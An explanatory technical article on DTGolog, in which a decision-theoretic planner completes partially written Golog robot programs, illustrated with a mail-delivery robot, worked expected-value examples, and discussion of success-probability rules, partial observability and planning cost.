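# Partly written control programs completed by a decision-theoretic planner: what to fix and what to delegate

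## What is a control program with choices left open?

A robot's control program determines which action the robot takes next. Ordinarily the programmer decides every step in advance. In a *partial program*, the programmer decides only some of the steps and marks *choice points*, where the robot may continue in more than one way. A planner, meaning software that works out a course of action from a model of the world and an objective, then chooses how the robot continues at each choice point. A clear example is DTGolog, a robot programming language that Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues described in *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (2000). They tried it on an office robot that carries mail from a mailroom to people's offices.

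### Programming and planning

DTGolog combines two older ways of controlling a robot that researchers had mostly developed separately. In the first, a programmer writes instructions for the robot using high-level actions such as "go to this office". In the second, the programmer describes what each action does and states a goal or a measure of success, and the robot plans what to do.

Hand-written programs run fast and suit tasks where the right procedure is obvious. They get harder to write as the right action depends on more circumstances. Suppose the mail robot has letters for three people. One has an urgent deadline but is often out, another is nearly always in, and the third has an office close to the mailroom. A hand-written rule for delivery order would have to weigh priority against the chance of finding each person and the time remaining, and somebody would have to revise it whenever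 one of these changed.

Planning removes that burden from the programmer but can require a great deal of computation. A classical planner for uncertain worlds lists every state the world can be in, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the list. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and thirty give more than a billion. A planner can avoid the list by searching forward from the present state, but then the tree of possible futures grows with every step it looks ahead. With five possible actions at each step, ten steps give almost ten million action sequences, not counting the different outcomes each action might have. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), who worked on the same family of robot languages, thought that planning from scratch might be too demanding in all but simple settings when a robot works in a changing and incompletely known world.

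Boutilier and colleagues argue for combining programming with planning because a designer often has a good idea of the general structure of a good controller but cannot commit to certain details. She can write down the structure and leave the details to the planner, which then has far fewer possibilities to compare.

### Markov decision processes and policies

The planner in DTGolog works on a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model of acting under uncertainty. It has four components:

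- a finite set of states, each a complete description of the relevant facts (for the mail robot, where it is, whose mail is waiting and whose mail it carries);
- a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities Pr(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s), which assigns a number to each state.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot that sets off for a location arrives there with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in the hallway. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on earlier events, which is what "Markov" means. DTGolog also assumes that the process is *fully observable*, meaning that the robot can find out how an action turned out, even though it cannot predict this with certainty. The physical mail robot had a button for this purpose, which the recipient pressed to acknowledge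 the delivery. If nobody pressed it within a set time, the robot recorded a failed attempt and moved on.

The *horizon* H is the number of steps ahead that the planner considers. A *policy*, usually written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, given how many steps remain. The remaining steps matter because an action that pays off only after a long trip is worth starting with twenty steps left and worthless with two. The value of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards along the way:

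V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_H) ]

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the state after one action, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, each course of events weighted by its probability. An optimal policy is one that makes this value as large as possible.

The mail robot earned a separate reward for each successful delivery, and the reward shrank steadily to zero at the recipient's deadline. Boutilier and colleagues give the example 30 − t/10, where t is the time of delivery, so mail delivered immediately is worth 30 and mail delivered at time 300 is worth nothing. Deliveries can be given different priorities by raising the starting value or making the decline steeper. The formula doesn't specify the order of deliveries, so the planner has to work it out from the rewards and the probabilities.

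### Golog

The programming half of DTGolog comes from Golog, a language that Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997) proposed for uses such as the high-level control of robots and industrial processes. Golog programs look much like programs in a conventional language, except that the basic instructions are actions in the world and the programmer also supplies a logical description of those actions.

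That description uses the *situation calculus*, a logical language for worlds that change through action. A *situation* is a history, the sequence of actions performed so far. S₀ is the starting situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. So do(go(office), do(pickUpMail, S₀)) is the history in which the robot picked up the mail and then went to the office. Hofmann (2023) explains in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* that two different sequences of actions never lead to the same situation, even if they leave every object in the same place. This is useful in DTGolog because, if actions carry the time at which they occur, the history contains the time of each delivery. The reward can then depend on lateness even if the facts of the state don't include a clock.

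Each action has a *precondition*, which states when the action is possible. In the code *Delivery Robot in Prolog*, for example, the robot can give a person mail only if it is carrying that person's mail and is at that person's office. Other axioms describe the effects of actions. In Hofmann's example, a robot holds an object if it has just picked the object up, or if it was already holding it and has not just put it down. Before the robot moves, a computer can use the preconditions and effects to determine which runs of a program are possible.

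Golog's constructs are these, with readable words in place of its logical symbols:

| Construct | Example | Meaning | Leaves a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | pick up mail; go to office | Do the first, then the second | No |
| Test | mail waiting for p? | Go on only if this is true now | No |
| Choice between subprograms | deliver mail OR deliver coffee | Do one of the two | Yes |
| Choice of argument | choose p from people: deliverTo(p) | Pick a value for p and use it in what follows | Yes |
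| Conditional | if mail waiting then … else … | Take the branch that the condition selects | No |
| Loop | while mail waiting: … | Repeat as long as the condition holds | No |
| Procedure | deliverTo(p) | Run a named subprogram, which may call itself | Only if its body does |

Golog differs from an ordinary language in its two choice constructs, which work closely with the test. Take the program "choose p from people; mail waiting for p?; go to p's office", and suppose that only Carla has mail. If the interpreter, the software that executes the program, tries Ann for p, the test fails and so does that run. With Carla the test succeeds. A test after a choice point therefore filters the choice, and it is called a *guard* when the programmer puts it there to block unwanted continuations. In *IndiGolog*, which presents a later member of the family, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues describe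 the interpreter as reasoning about preconditions and effects to find a legal run that reaches the end of the program.

The original Golog accepts any such run. The language had practical uses even without probabilities. It controlled a museum tour-guide robot, and Boutilier and colleagues report that it handled interaction with users and scheduled more than 2,400 exhibits. Lespérance, Tam and Jenkin wrote a mail-delivery controller in ConGolog, which extends Golog with interrupts and concurrent processes. The *Sequential, Temporal Golog Program for a Coffee Delivery Robot* picks a person whose requested time window the robot can still meet.

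But an interpreter that accepts any successful run has no basis for choosing whether to serve Ann or Bob first when both orders are possible, and it cannot use the fact that Ann is probably out. DTGolog adds a reward function and actions with uncertain outcomes. Its interpreter compares the open continuations by expected reward and returns a policy that settles every choice point. Such a policy is a *completion* of the program, and the *best completion* is the one with the highest expected reward among all that the program allows. In a thesis on DTGolog, Pham uses the same vocabulary and describes the system as completing a partial Golog program.

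The code in *An Offline Decision Theoretic Golog Interpreter* (1999) gives a small example of the difference between the two languages. It has two ways to choose an argument. The older one takes some value that fits, while the newer one, pickBest, tries each value in a finite list and keeps the one with the best result.

### The mail-delivery program

The program that Boutilier and colleagues gave their robot is short. In readable form:

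```
while someone has mail waiting and the robot has not yet tried them:
    choose p from people:
        test: p has mail waiting and the robot has not yet tried p
        deliverTo(p)

procedure deliverTo(p):
    pick up p's mail
    go to p's office
    give p the mail
    return to the mailroom
```

The condition appears twice. In the first line, it tests whether anybody still qualifies, and so whether the loop should continue. After the choice, it serves as a guard that rules out every p who does not qualify.

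The program fixes most of the robot's behaviour. A delivery always has the same four stages in the same order. The robot serves one person at a time and returns to the mailroom after each. The guard on the loop limits it to at most one attempt per person. Without the guard, a robot that found an important recipient absent could keep going back to the same empty office, because the mail would still be waiting and the reward still available.

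The program leaves open only the identity of p on each pass through the loop. The authors divided the work this way because the stages of a delivery are obvious to anyone who knows the building, but the best order of deliveries is not. That order depends on how likely each person is to be in, how much each delivery is worth and how quickly that worth declines.

A completion of this program can make the order of deliveries depend on their outcomes. The robot makes its second choice after it knows how the first delivery went, and if that attempt failed, the other rewards fell while the robot waited. For example, one completion sends the robot to Ann first, then to Bob and Carla if she takes her mail, or to Carla and then Bob if she is out. With three people there are six fixed orders. If each attempt can succeed or fail, and the next choice can depend on the result, there are twelve completions,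 because there are three ways to start and, for each of the two outcomes, two ways to continue, after which only one person remains.

Chance and choice both make the future branch. Whether Ann is in her office is a matter of chance, so the model attaches a probability to it and the planner averages over the possible outcomes. At a choice point, such as whether the robot goes to Ann or to Bob, the program leaves the decision to the planner, which picks the best branch.

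The programmer also fixes many choices by deciding what counts as a single action. On the real robot, "go to p's office" starts a separate navigation package that finds the robot's position, plans a path and avoids collisions. The planner has no access to these steps, so it can choose a destination but not a route. Hofmann's thesis is largely about cases where such a division causes problems. One of his robots has a camera that needs time to start up, so the robot should switch it on well before grasping anything. If switching on the camera is part of the action "grasp", a planner that can only choose whole actions can't start the camera early, and the robot has to wait.

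### From full programming to full planning

The same language accommodates programs with no open choices and programs with nothing but open choices. At one end stands a program such as

```
deliverTo(ann); deliverTo(bob); deliverTo(carla)
```

which has no choice points. It has a single completion, and the interpreter has nothing to decide, though it can still calculate what the program is worth. At the other end stands

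```
repeat until the horizon:
    choose a from all actions:
        do a
```

which allows any feasible action at any time. Preconditions still apply, so the robot cannot hand over mail that it does not carry, but the program itself contributes no guidance. Its best completion is an optimal policy for the whole MDP up to the horizon, and finding it costs as much as planning without a program. Belle (2020), in *Logic, Probability and Action*, gives the same pair of extremes for plain Golog, where the second program tries actions until it reaches a goal.

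The mail-delivery program lies in between, and a programmer can move it either way with small edits. If Ann's mail must always go first, the programmer can write deliverTo(ann) before the loop, which removes Ann from the later choices and so shrinks the set of policies the program allows. To let the robot consider carrying two people's mail on one trip, the programmer can enlarge that set by loosening deliverTo so that the robot may pick up a second bundle before it leaves the mailroom. Other researchers had used finite-state machines to impose similar restrictions on MDPs, but Boutilier and colleagues considered a programming language more natural.

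The planner finds the best policy in that set, which need not contain an optimal policy for the MDP. If Π is the set of policies that a program allows, the best completion maximises V(π) over Π only, so its value can equal but never exceed that of an optimal policy. Boutilier and colleagues explicitly accept this risk in exchange for a smaller search. They hold that a point between the two extremes is often the most useful one for robot programs, and Belle makes the same judgement about Golog.

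## How does the planner make the choices left to it?

DTGolog's interpreter finds the best completion of a program with a recursive procedure that Boutilier and colleagues named BestDo. The procedure takes a program, a starting situation and a horizon. It returns a policy, along with that policy's *value* (its expected total reward) and *success probability* (the probability that the robot can run the program under the policy without having to abandon it). For the mail robot, the inputs would be the delivery program, the starting situation S₀ and a horizon long enough for all the deliveries.

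The policy is a small program made up of actions, sensing steps and if-then-else branches, because the robot may need to do different things depending on how its actions turn out. A single sequence of actions, as in the original Golog, wouldn't allow this.

BestDo works on the first instruction of the program and calls itself on the rest. Soutchanski's *An On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog Interpreter* describes how the interpreter looks ahead along every branch to the last choice point, makes that choice, and then works back towards the start. When it makes an early choice, it has already calculated the best way to continue after each alternative.

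### One rule for each kind of instruction

In the formulas below, δ is the part of the program after the first instruction, s is the current situation, h is the number of steps left and R(s) is the reward for s. V is the value and Suc the success probability of running a program from s with h steps left.

The recursion ends when no steps remain. BestDo then drops whatever is left of the program and returns an empty policy:

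V(δ, s, 0) = R(s)

Suc(δ, s, 0) = 1

An empty program gives the same two numbers. Pham (2006) explains in *Applying DTGolog to Large-scale Domains* why a program that the horizon cuts off halfway has a success probability of 1. Events after the horizon do not matter to the decision, so the calculation counts as successfully finished. A short horizon can therefore hide a failure. If the twentieth action of a program is impossible and the horizon is ten, BestDo still reports a success probability of 1.

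Suppose now that the program begins with a deterministic action a, one with a single certain effect, such as picking up mail. If the precondition of a holds in s, then

V(a; δ, s, h) = R(s) + V(δ, do(a, s), h − 1)

and the success probability is that of the rest of the program. If the precondition doesn't hold, the policy is a special action called Stop, with value R(s) and success probability 0. After Stop, the robot gives up on the program and waits for new instructions. It earns nothing more, but it keeps the rewards it has already earned and pays no penalty.

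A stochastic action needs more machinery. DTGolog lists its possible outcomes and treats each outcome as a deterministic action that "nature" performs instead of the robot. When the robot tries to give Ray his mail, for example, nature chooses between a successful and a failed handover. The programmer describes the effects of each outcome in the ordinary Golog way and adds its probability. If the outcomes are n₁ to n_k, the formulas are

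V(a; δ, s, h) = R(s) + Σᵢ prob(nᵢ, s) × V(δ, do(nᵢ, s), h − 1)

Suc(a; δ, s, h) = Σᵢ prob(nᵢ, s) × Suc(δ, do(nᵢ, s), h − 1)

The sums cover only the outcomes that are possible in s. BestDo doesn't rescale their probabilities, so the programmer has to make sure they add up to 1.

The robot also needs to find out which outcome occurred. For each one, the programmer supplies a *sense condition*, a fact that the robot can check and that is true only if nature chose that outcome. If the robot finds itself at the office, the trip succeeded, and if it finds itself in the hallway, the trip failed. The policy for a stochastic action with two outcomes then has this form:

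```
do a
sense the outcome
if the sense condition of n1 holds: best policy after n1
else if the sense condition of n2 holds: best policy after n2
else: Stop
```

The term R(s) in the value formula appears in Pham's version and in the code of *An Offline Decision Theoretic Golog Interpreter*, but not in the formula printed in the original paper. The omission looks like a mistake, because the formula as printed would drop the reward for one action whenever the next action was stochastic.

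If a test's condition is true in s, BestDo continues with δ. If it is false, the result is Stop, with value R(s) and success probability 0, as for an impossible action. A test uses up no steps. While a loop's condition is true, BestDo treats the loop as its body followed by the same loop again.

At a choice between subprograms A and B, BestDo evaluates both and keeps the better one. If we ignore success probability for the moment, the formula is

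V((A OR B); δ, s, h) = max{ V(A; δ, s, h), V(B; δ, s, h) }

The rest of the program, δ, appears on both sides of the comparison, so BestDo evaluates each subprogram together with everything that comes after it. A delivery with a small reward can still be the better choice if it leaves the robot close to its next job.

A choice of argument is shorthand for a choice between subprograms. "Choose p from {Ray, Craig}: deliverTo(p)" becomes "deliverTo(Ray) OR deliverTo(Craig)", so the list of candidates must be finite. If the programmer leaves an action's time open within an interval, Boutilier and colleagues propose choosing the time that gives the highest reward on reaching the next situation. For mail that loses value by the minute, that is the earliest possible time.

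These rules are closely related to the standard method for MDPs. For the program that allows any action at any step, they combine into

V_h(s) = R(s) + max_a Σ_s′ Pr(s, a, s′) × V_{h−1}(s′)

which is the *Bellman equation* for a finite horizon. It states that the best value with h steps left is the present reward plus the best achievable average over the next states. A more restrictive program keeps the same arithmetic but gives the maximum fewer alternatives to range over.

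### Ray first or Craig first?

Boutilier and colleagues mention two recipients, Ray with high priority and Craig with low priority. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The robot starts in the mailroom at time 0 with mail waiting for both men. Each trip takes 5 minutes out and 5 minutes back, whether or not the person is in. Ray's mail is worth 30 − t if he gets it at time t, and Craig's is worth 20 − 0.5t. Ray is in with probability 0.8 and Craig with probability 0.9. All movements succeed, so only the handover is stochastic.

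The program is the delivery loop, which allows one attempt per person. Each attempt takes about six basic actions: pick up the mail, set off, arrive, hand over the mail, start back, and return. Two attempts therefore need a horizon of 12, which is consistent with the horizon of about 30 that Boutilier and colleagues give for five people.

At the first choice point, BestDo has to evaluate both Ray and Craig, and it starts with Ray. The robot reaches his office at time 5, when his mail is worth 25. With probability 0.8 he takes it, and with probability 0.2 he is out and the robot earns nothing. Either way, the robot is back in the mailroom at time 10 with Craig's mail still to deliver.

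BestDo now reaches the second choice point and again tries both names. With Ray, the guard fails because the robot has already tried him, so this branch ends in Stop with success probability 0. With Craig, the robot arrives at time 15, when his mail is worth 20 − 7.5 = 12.5. He is in with probability 0.9, so the branch is worth 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25. BestDo keeps Craig. After that attempt nobody qualifies, so the loop and the program end.

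Working back to the handover at Ray's office, BestDo averages over the two outcomes:

0.8 × (25 + 11.25) + 0.2 × (0 + 11.25) = 31.25

The second delivery has the same value in both cases, so the sum simplifies:

- Ray first: 0.8 × 25 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 20 + 11.25 = 31.25
- Craig first: 0.9 × 17.5 + 0.8 × 15 = 15.75 + 12 = 27.75

BestDo sends the robot to Ray first. If he were in much less often, Craig would go first.

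Both orders have a success probability of 1, because success means running the program to its end, whether or not the robot delivers any mail. If Ray is out, the program still has a next step, so the robot can continue. There is a 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance that both men are out, in which case the robot completes the program without delivering anything.

The result changes if the robot can get stuck. Suppose that a trip to Craig's office ends in the hallway with probability 0.1. The robot can't hand over mail from there, so the precondition of the next action fails and the policy is Stop. Both orders have a success probability of 0.9, but their values fall by different amounts. Ray first is worth 20 + 0.9 × 11.25 = 30.125. Craig first is worth 0.9 × 27.75 = 24.975, because a robot that gets stuck on the way to Craig never sets off for Ray. The programmer could avoid this by adding an instruction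 for the hallway, such as trying the trip again.

In their own experiments, Boutilier and colleagues report success probabilities of 0.94 with three people, 0.93 with four and 0.88 with five. They do not break these figures down by cause. An early Stop of the kind just described is one way such a program's success probability can fall below 1.

The horizon can also change the decision. Suppose that all movements succeed, as before, but Ray is in with probability 0.6. With a horizon of six, BestDo counts only one delivery, so it compares 0.6 × 25 = 15 for Ray with 15.75 for Craig and sends the robot to Craig. With a horizon of 12, going to Ray first is worth 15 + 11.25 = 26.25 and going to Craig first is worth 15.75 + 9 = 24.75, so the robot goes to Ray. Ray's mail loses value twice as fast as Craig's, but the shorter horizon leaves out the value lost by making Ray wait.

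### Following the program and earning reward

When DTGolog makes a choice, it compares the options' success probabilities as well as their values, because a robot can sometimes earn more reward by abandoning its program than by following it. The formula for choices above compared only the values.

Guards show why this matters. Suppose each trip loses 2 points and the one delivery left, Craig's, earns 1 point on average, so serving Craig is worth −1. If the planner chooses Ray again, the guard fails and the robot stops, which is worth 0. A planner that compared only values would choose Ray because the guard rules him out, which ends the program and avoids the loss.

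Boutilier and colleagues prevent this with what they call a mild lexicographic preference. A lexicographic rule compares one quantity first and turns to a second only when the first doesn't settle the matter. For two branches with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and values v₁ and v₂, DTGolog's rule is:

- if one success probability is zero and the other is positive, take the branch with the positive one;
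- otherwise, take the branch with the higher value.

In the example, the robot serves Craig even if the net reward is negative, because the branch that serves him has a positive probability of success and the branch that chooses Ray has none.

However, the rule only distinguishes a success probability of zero from one above zero. Imagine a program in which the robot chooses between two delivery rounds and must then return a master key. The first round is worth 21 on average, but 99% of the time it leaves the robot stranded and unable to return the key. The second is worth 20, and the robot always returns the key afterwards. DTGolog picks the first round, because both success probabilities are positive and 21 is more than 20. If the first round's success probability were zero instead of 1%, DTGolog would pick the second.

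A designer who models a one-in-a-million chance of getting free can therefore get a different policy from one who leaves it out. BestDo reports the success probability of the policy it returns, so a person who reads the output would see 0.01 and could rewrite the program, but the interpreter makes no further use of the number.

The published code also has a gap here. If both branches have a success probability of zero and the first has the higher value, none of the code's comparison clauses applies, so the comparison fails, although the rule in the paper would select the first branch. Whether this happens can depend on the order in which the programmer listed the branches.

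Boutilier and colleagues present their rule as one option and note that the right comparison depends on how one interprets a program's advice. Several alternatives exist, and each treats the key example differently.

The designer could have the planner always maximise the success probability and use value only to break ties. The robot would then return the key, but the planner would also give up 1,000 points of reward to raise the success probability from 0.98 to 0.99, which few designers would want.

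The planner can also maximise v + λp, where λ is the number of points that finishing the program is worth. This amounts to adding a reward of λ at the end of the program. In the example with the key, the planner chooses the second round if 20 + λ is greater than 21 + 0.01λ, so any λ above about 1.01 is enough. The designer has to decide how many points of mail delivery a returned key is worth, which may be hard but makes the trade-off explicit.

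A designer might also set a minimum probability of success, for example by choosing the highest-value policy among those that succeed at least 95% of the time. This is probably the easiest of the three to explain to the robot's users, but it is harder to compute, for a reason that also affects DTGolog's own rule.

### When working backwards gives the wrong answer

BestDo uses *dynamic programming*, which solves a problem from the end backwards and keeps only the best continuation at each choice point. This is sound only if the continuation that looks best at the choice point is also part of the best overall policy. Boutilier and colleagues warn that some ways of combining success and value would violate this condition and require a revised search procedure.

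A planner that works backwards can reject the best policy when the designer sets a minimum success probability for the whole program. Suppose the minimum is 90%. After the first action, the robot has a 0.9 probability of reaching a situation from which the program always completes. With probability 0.1, it reaches a choice between X, which is worth 50 but never completes, and Y, which is worth 5 and always completes. A policy that includes X succeeds 90% of the time, so it meets the requirement and has the higher value. But a planner that works backwards and applies the 90% minimum at the choice point rejects X, because its success probability there is zero. To choose correctly, the planner would have to take into account how much of the permitted failure the other branches had already used.

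The strict success-first rule and the rule that maximises v + λp do not have this problem. When the planner works back through a chance event, it multiplies the numbers for both alternatives by the same probability and adds the same amounts from the other outcomes, so whichever alternative was ahead stays ahead.

Boutilier and colleagues' own rule is also safe if no chance event comes before the choice, because earlier deterministic actions add the same reward to both branches and leave the success probabilities unchanged. It is not safe in general, although they state that it is.

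Here is a counterexample. A robot sets off for an office. With probability 0.5 it arrives, completes the program and earns 10. With probability 0.5 it ends up in the hallway, where the program offers X, worth 12 with no chance of completion, or Y, worth 2 with certain completion. At this choice point DTGolog picks Y, since X has a success probability of zero. Compare the two complete policies:

| Choice in the hallway | Value of the whole policy | Success probability of the whole policy |
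|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 1 |

Both policies have a positive success probability, so DTGolog's rule, applied to whole policies, prefers the one worth 11, but BestDo returns the one worth 6. The results differ because the rule treats a zero success probability as a special case. X has no chance of success by itself, but a policy that contains X can succeed because the robot may reach the office without facing the choice.

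One can defend BestDo's behaviour here by reading the rule as a requirement that, at every choice point, the robot avoid any branch that is certain to fail if another might succeed. This is reasonable when the designer wants the program's steps carried out. A robot in the hallway that can still follow its instructions should perhaps do so, whatever might have happened had it reached the office. On this reading, though, BestDo returns the most valuable policy that meets the requirement, and a policy that violates it may have a higher value. The difference arises only when a program contains high-value branches that are certain to fail. In the Ray and Craig example with reliable movement, every branch that passes the guard is certain to succeed, so maximising value alone among those branches gives the same answer.

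### What the programmer has to know

BestDo takes as given the probability that the programmer supplies for each outcome in each situation. It calculates the same result, 31.25, whether the 0.8 for Ray comes from a year of records or from a guess, and it gives no margin of error.

The list of outcomes also has to be complete, because a policy has no useful branch for an event that the model leaves out. In Soutchanski's example, a robot sets off from (0, 0) towards (2, 3), stops, and finds from its sensors that it is at (4, 4) because somebody has carried it there. A policy computed in advance from a model of the robot's own actions would not cover this.

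Full observability also requires the robot to know its starting situation. BestDo treats the sensing after each stochastic action as free and always accurate, and doesn't count it towards the horizon.

Programs that themselves call for measurements cause further difficulty. Suppose a program tells the robot to measure its battery voltage and then branches on the reading. The original interpreter computes the whole policy before the robot moves, and Soutchanski points out that it cannot compute an optimal one without information about which readings are possible.

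Soutchanski's solution was an *on-line* interpreter, which alternates between planning and acting. It computes a policy for the program, has the robot perform the first action, reads the sensors, and then plans again for the rest of the program. The programmer can also mark a part of the program for the interpreter to plan separately. If that part ends with the battery measurement, the robot has the reading before the interpreter plans the branches that depend on it. Soutchanski tested the interpreter on the same model of robot that had carried the mail.

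The finite horizon is the easiest assumption to relax. Boutilier and colleagues note that a program guaranteed to end needs no horizon. For tasks that go on indefinitely, the interpreter can use *discounting*, which multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ for some number γ between 0 and 1. Rewards far enough ahead then count for so little that the interpreter can ignore them and still find a policy as close to optimal as the designer likes.

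### When the robot cannot be sure what happened

Boutilier and colleagues considered partial observability important for wider use of DTGolog, but left it for later work. The standard model for it is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the robot receives observations that give evidence about the state without necessarily revealing it. *A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture with a Logic-Based Planner for Agents in Stochastic Domains* (Rens, 2010) extended DTGolog to POMDPs with a procedure called BestDoPO.

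The main change is to replace the single current situation with a *belief state*, which lists the situations the robot might be in and the probability of each. One of Rens's examples has four positions in a row, and the agent initially assigns them probabilities of 0.04, 0.95, 0 and 0.01.

After each action and observation, the planner updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Take the button that recipients press to acknowledge their mail. Suppose that Ray is in with probability 0.8, that he always takes his mail if he is in, but that he forgets to press the button one time in ten. Nobody else presses it. If the robot registers no press, there are two explanations:

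- Ray took the mail and forgot the button: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Ray was out: 0.2

The probability that Ray has his mail is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 29%. The original DTGolog would record a failed delivery and treat it as certain. A planner for POMDPs uses the 29% in its later calculations. If the program allowed a second trip to Ray, the planner would account for the chance that the trip was unnecessary.

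With full observability, the planner can pick a different branch for each situation, but in a POMDP it has to pick one branch for each belief state, because a robot can't act differently in two situations that it can't tell apart. The planner averages the value of each branch over all the situations in the belief state and compares the averages.

This makes the calculation larger. If an action has two possible outcomes in each situation, the list of situations can double with every step. Rens tried to limit the list by dropping situations whose probability fell below a cut-off and, in another version, by keeping only a fixed number of the most likely ones. Both methods reduce the computation but may discard the situation the robot is really in.

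Partial observability also complicates the meaning of the program. The guard "p has mail waiting" is either true or false in a single situation, but a belief state can include situations where it is true and others where it is false. After the missing button press, there is about a 71% chance that Ray's mail is still waiting. An extension of DTGolog has to specify whether the program can continue past the guard in such a case, and whether an action can be executed when its precondition is uncertain in the same way.

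## How much computation do the program's constraints save?

BestDo evaluates every continuation the program allows, so its running time depends mainly on the number of branches in its search tree. A branch is one complete course of events, from the starting situation to the horizon or the end of the program.

### Counting the branches

Suppose that a robot can take any of 10 actions at every step and that the horizon is 30. There are then 10³⁰ possible action sequences. If each action also has two possible outcomes, every step multiplies the number of branches by 20 instead of 10, and the tree has 20³⁰ branches, or about 10³⁹. With b actions, k outcomes per action and horizon H, the number is

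(b × k)^H

Preconditions rule out many of these branches on a real robot, but the number still grows exponentially with the horizon.

The mail-delivery program reduces both the number of alternatives and the number of times the robot has to choose. With five people, the robot has five alternatives at the first choice point, four at the second, and so on, which gives 5! = 120 orders of delivery. Only five of the roughly 30 steps involve a choice, because deliverTo fixes the rest. If each handover can succeed or fail, each delivery doubles the number of branches, for a total of 120 × 2⁵ = 3,840 branches.

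For a program with c choice points in each run, m alternatives at each, and u uncertain actions with k outcomes each, the number of branches is

m^c × k^u

The horizon no longer appears in the formula. A long fixed sequence of deterministic actions adds its length to the calculation but doesn't multiply it.

Constraints do much less to reduce the branching caused by uncertain outcomes. A program with no choice points and thirty uncertain actions, each with two outcomes, still has 2³⁰ branches, more than a billion. For the mail robot, the trip out, the handover and the trip back are all uncertain. If the robot could carry on after every outcome, five deliveries would produce 120 × 8⁵ branches, or about 3.9 million. There are fewer if a failed trip leads to Stop, which ends the branch. A programmer can also keep uncertainty out of the tree by having lower-level software handle it, as the navigation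 package handles obstacles in the corridor.

### The mail-robot experiment

Boutilier and colleagues ran their interpreter with the delivery program and also with the program that allows any feasible action at any time. They report these approximate times:

| Program | Problem | Planning time | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feasible action | Horizon of 7 | 1 minute | Not reported |
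| Delivery program | 3 people | 1 second | 0.94 |
| Delivery program | 4 people | 9 seconds | 0.93 |
| Delivery program | 5 people (horizon about 30) | 6 minutes | 0.88 |

The interpreter could search the whole unconstrained tree only up to a horizon of seven steps, which is barely enough to plan a delivery to one person. Even if each of the 23 additional steps needed to reach a horizon of 30 only doubled the work, a one-minute search would grow to about 8.4 million minutes, or 16 years.

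The usual alternative to searching a tree is dynamic programming over a list of all the states. For five people and seven locations, Boutilier and colleagues report more than 2.7 billion states. They concluded that dynamic programming could not solve the problem without the program's constraints or some other structure. Storing one eight-byte number per state would take about 22 gigabytes, which a large server can hold today. But the list grows exponentially with the number of people, so a bigger computer could handle only a few more people. Pham points out that DTGolog avoids the list by searching forward.

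Both comparisons are with exhaustive methods. Boutilier and colleagues mention that planners can search MDPs more efficiently with heuristics, sampling and pruning, but they didn't try such a planner on the mail task. The program's advantage over a good unconstrained planner may therefore be smaller than it was in these comparisons, which also covered only one small domain.

The constrained times also grow steeply. Going from three people to four multiplied the planning time by about 9, and going from four to five multiplied it by about 40. If each handover has two outcomes and nothing else is uncertain, the number of branches goes from 48 to 384 to 3,840, which would suggest factors of 8 and 10. The paper doesn't explain the larger jump. Part of the reason may be that the interpreter works out facts such as the robot's location from the history of its actions, which gets longer with every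 delivery. A sixth person would multiply the number of branches by 12. Planning would take over an hour if the time grew by the same factor, and four hours if it grew by a factor of 40 again.

Boutilier and colleagues conjecture that the advantage of combining programming and planning will be even more evident in larger tasks. They imagine a robot that serves dozens of people, decides when to recharge its batteries and receives requests throughout the day, and they expect programs of the same type to keep the planning tractable. The delivery loop seems unlikely to achieve this with the interpreter they tested, because even twelve people can be served in 479 million orders, and two possible outcomes per handover bring the number of branches to about two trillion.

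Much of that work is repetition, however. Suppose each trip takes a fixed time, whether or not the person is in. After the robot tries Ann and then Bob, it has the same remaining problem as after Bob and then Ann, but a plain tree search solves this problem separately in each branch. A planner that stored its results would have to evaluate each possible next delivery only once for each set of people already tried. That means 80 evaluations for five people, compared with 3,165 in the tree, and about 25,000 for twelve. Boutilier and colleagues were already working on adding dynamic programming to DTGolog, along with abstraction and sampling.

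### Planning one part at a time

A designer with twelve recipients could constrain the program further. If the recipients work on three floors, four to a floor, the program could make the robot finish each floor before starting the next. This reduces the tree to 384³ branches, or about 57 million. The number is still large because BestDo plans the second floor again for every way the first might go, and the third for every way the first two might go.

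Soutchanski's on-line interpreter can avoid this repetition, but its cycle of planning and acting doesn't save computation by itself. Unless the programmer limits the search, the interpreter looks ahead through the whole remaining program in each cycle, which can take more computation in total than planning everything once in advance.

He therefore added two operators that limit the search. Suppose a program has a part A followed by a part B, each with many choices. With one operator, the interpreter makes the choices in A without considering B, then plans B for the situations in which the resulting policy for A might end. This restriction disappears after the robot performs its first action, because the rest of the program is no longer marked.

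The other operator applies until the robot has finished A. The interpreter ignores B until then, and afterwards plans B from the situation the robot has actually reached. If A has N₁ branches and B has N₂, the largest search has the larger of N₁ and N₂ branches, instead of N₁ × N₂. On the three floors, no single search would have more than 384 branches.

The saving is especially large when A ends with a measurement that could return many values. With 20 possible battery readings, for example, a planner that works in advance needs 20 plans, while the on-line interpreter needs one.

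Soutchanski meant the operators for parts that pose independent problems. If how A ends affects how well B can go, planning them separately may reduce the reward. He reports that the longer-lasting operator helped the interpreter compute policies for parts of a program in real time in his robot tests, but he gives no measurements. He also did not resolve how the robot could compute its next policy while carrying out the current one.

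### Planning during a soccer match

Robot soccer leaves much less time for planning than mail delivery does. In *Logic-based Robot Control in Highly Dynamic Domains*, Ferrein and Lakemeyer (2008) judge Soutchanski's approach generally infeasible in such real-time settings, probably because it replans after every action. They describe ReadyLog, a relative of Golog that they used to control robots in RoboCup soccer. Their robots plan only a few actions ahead because the other players soon make any longer plan obsolete.

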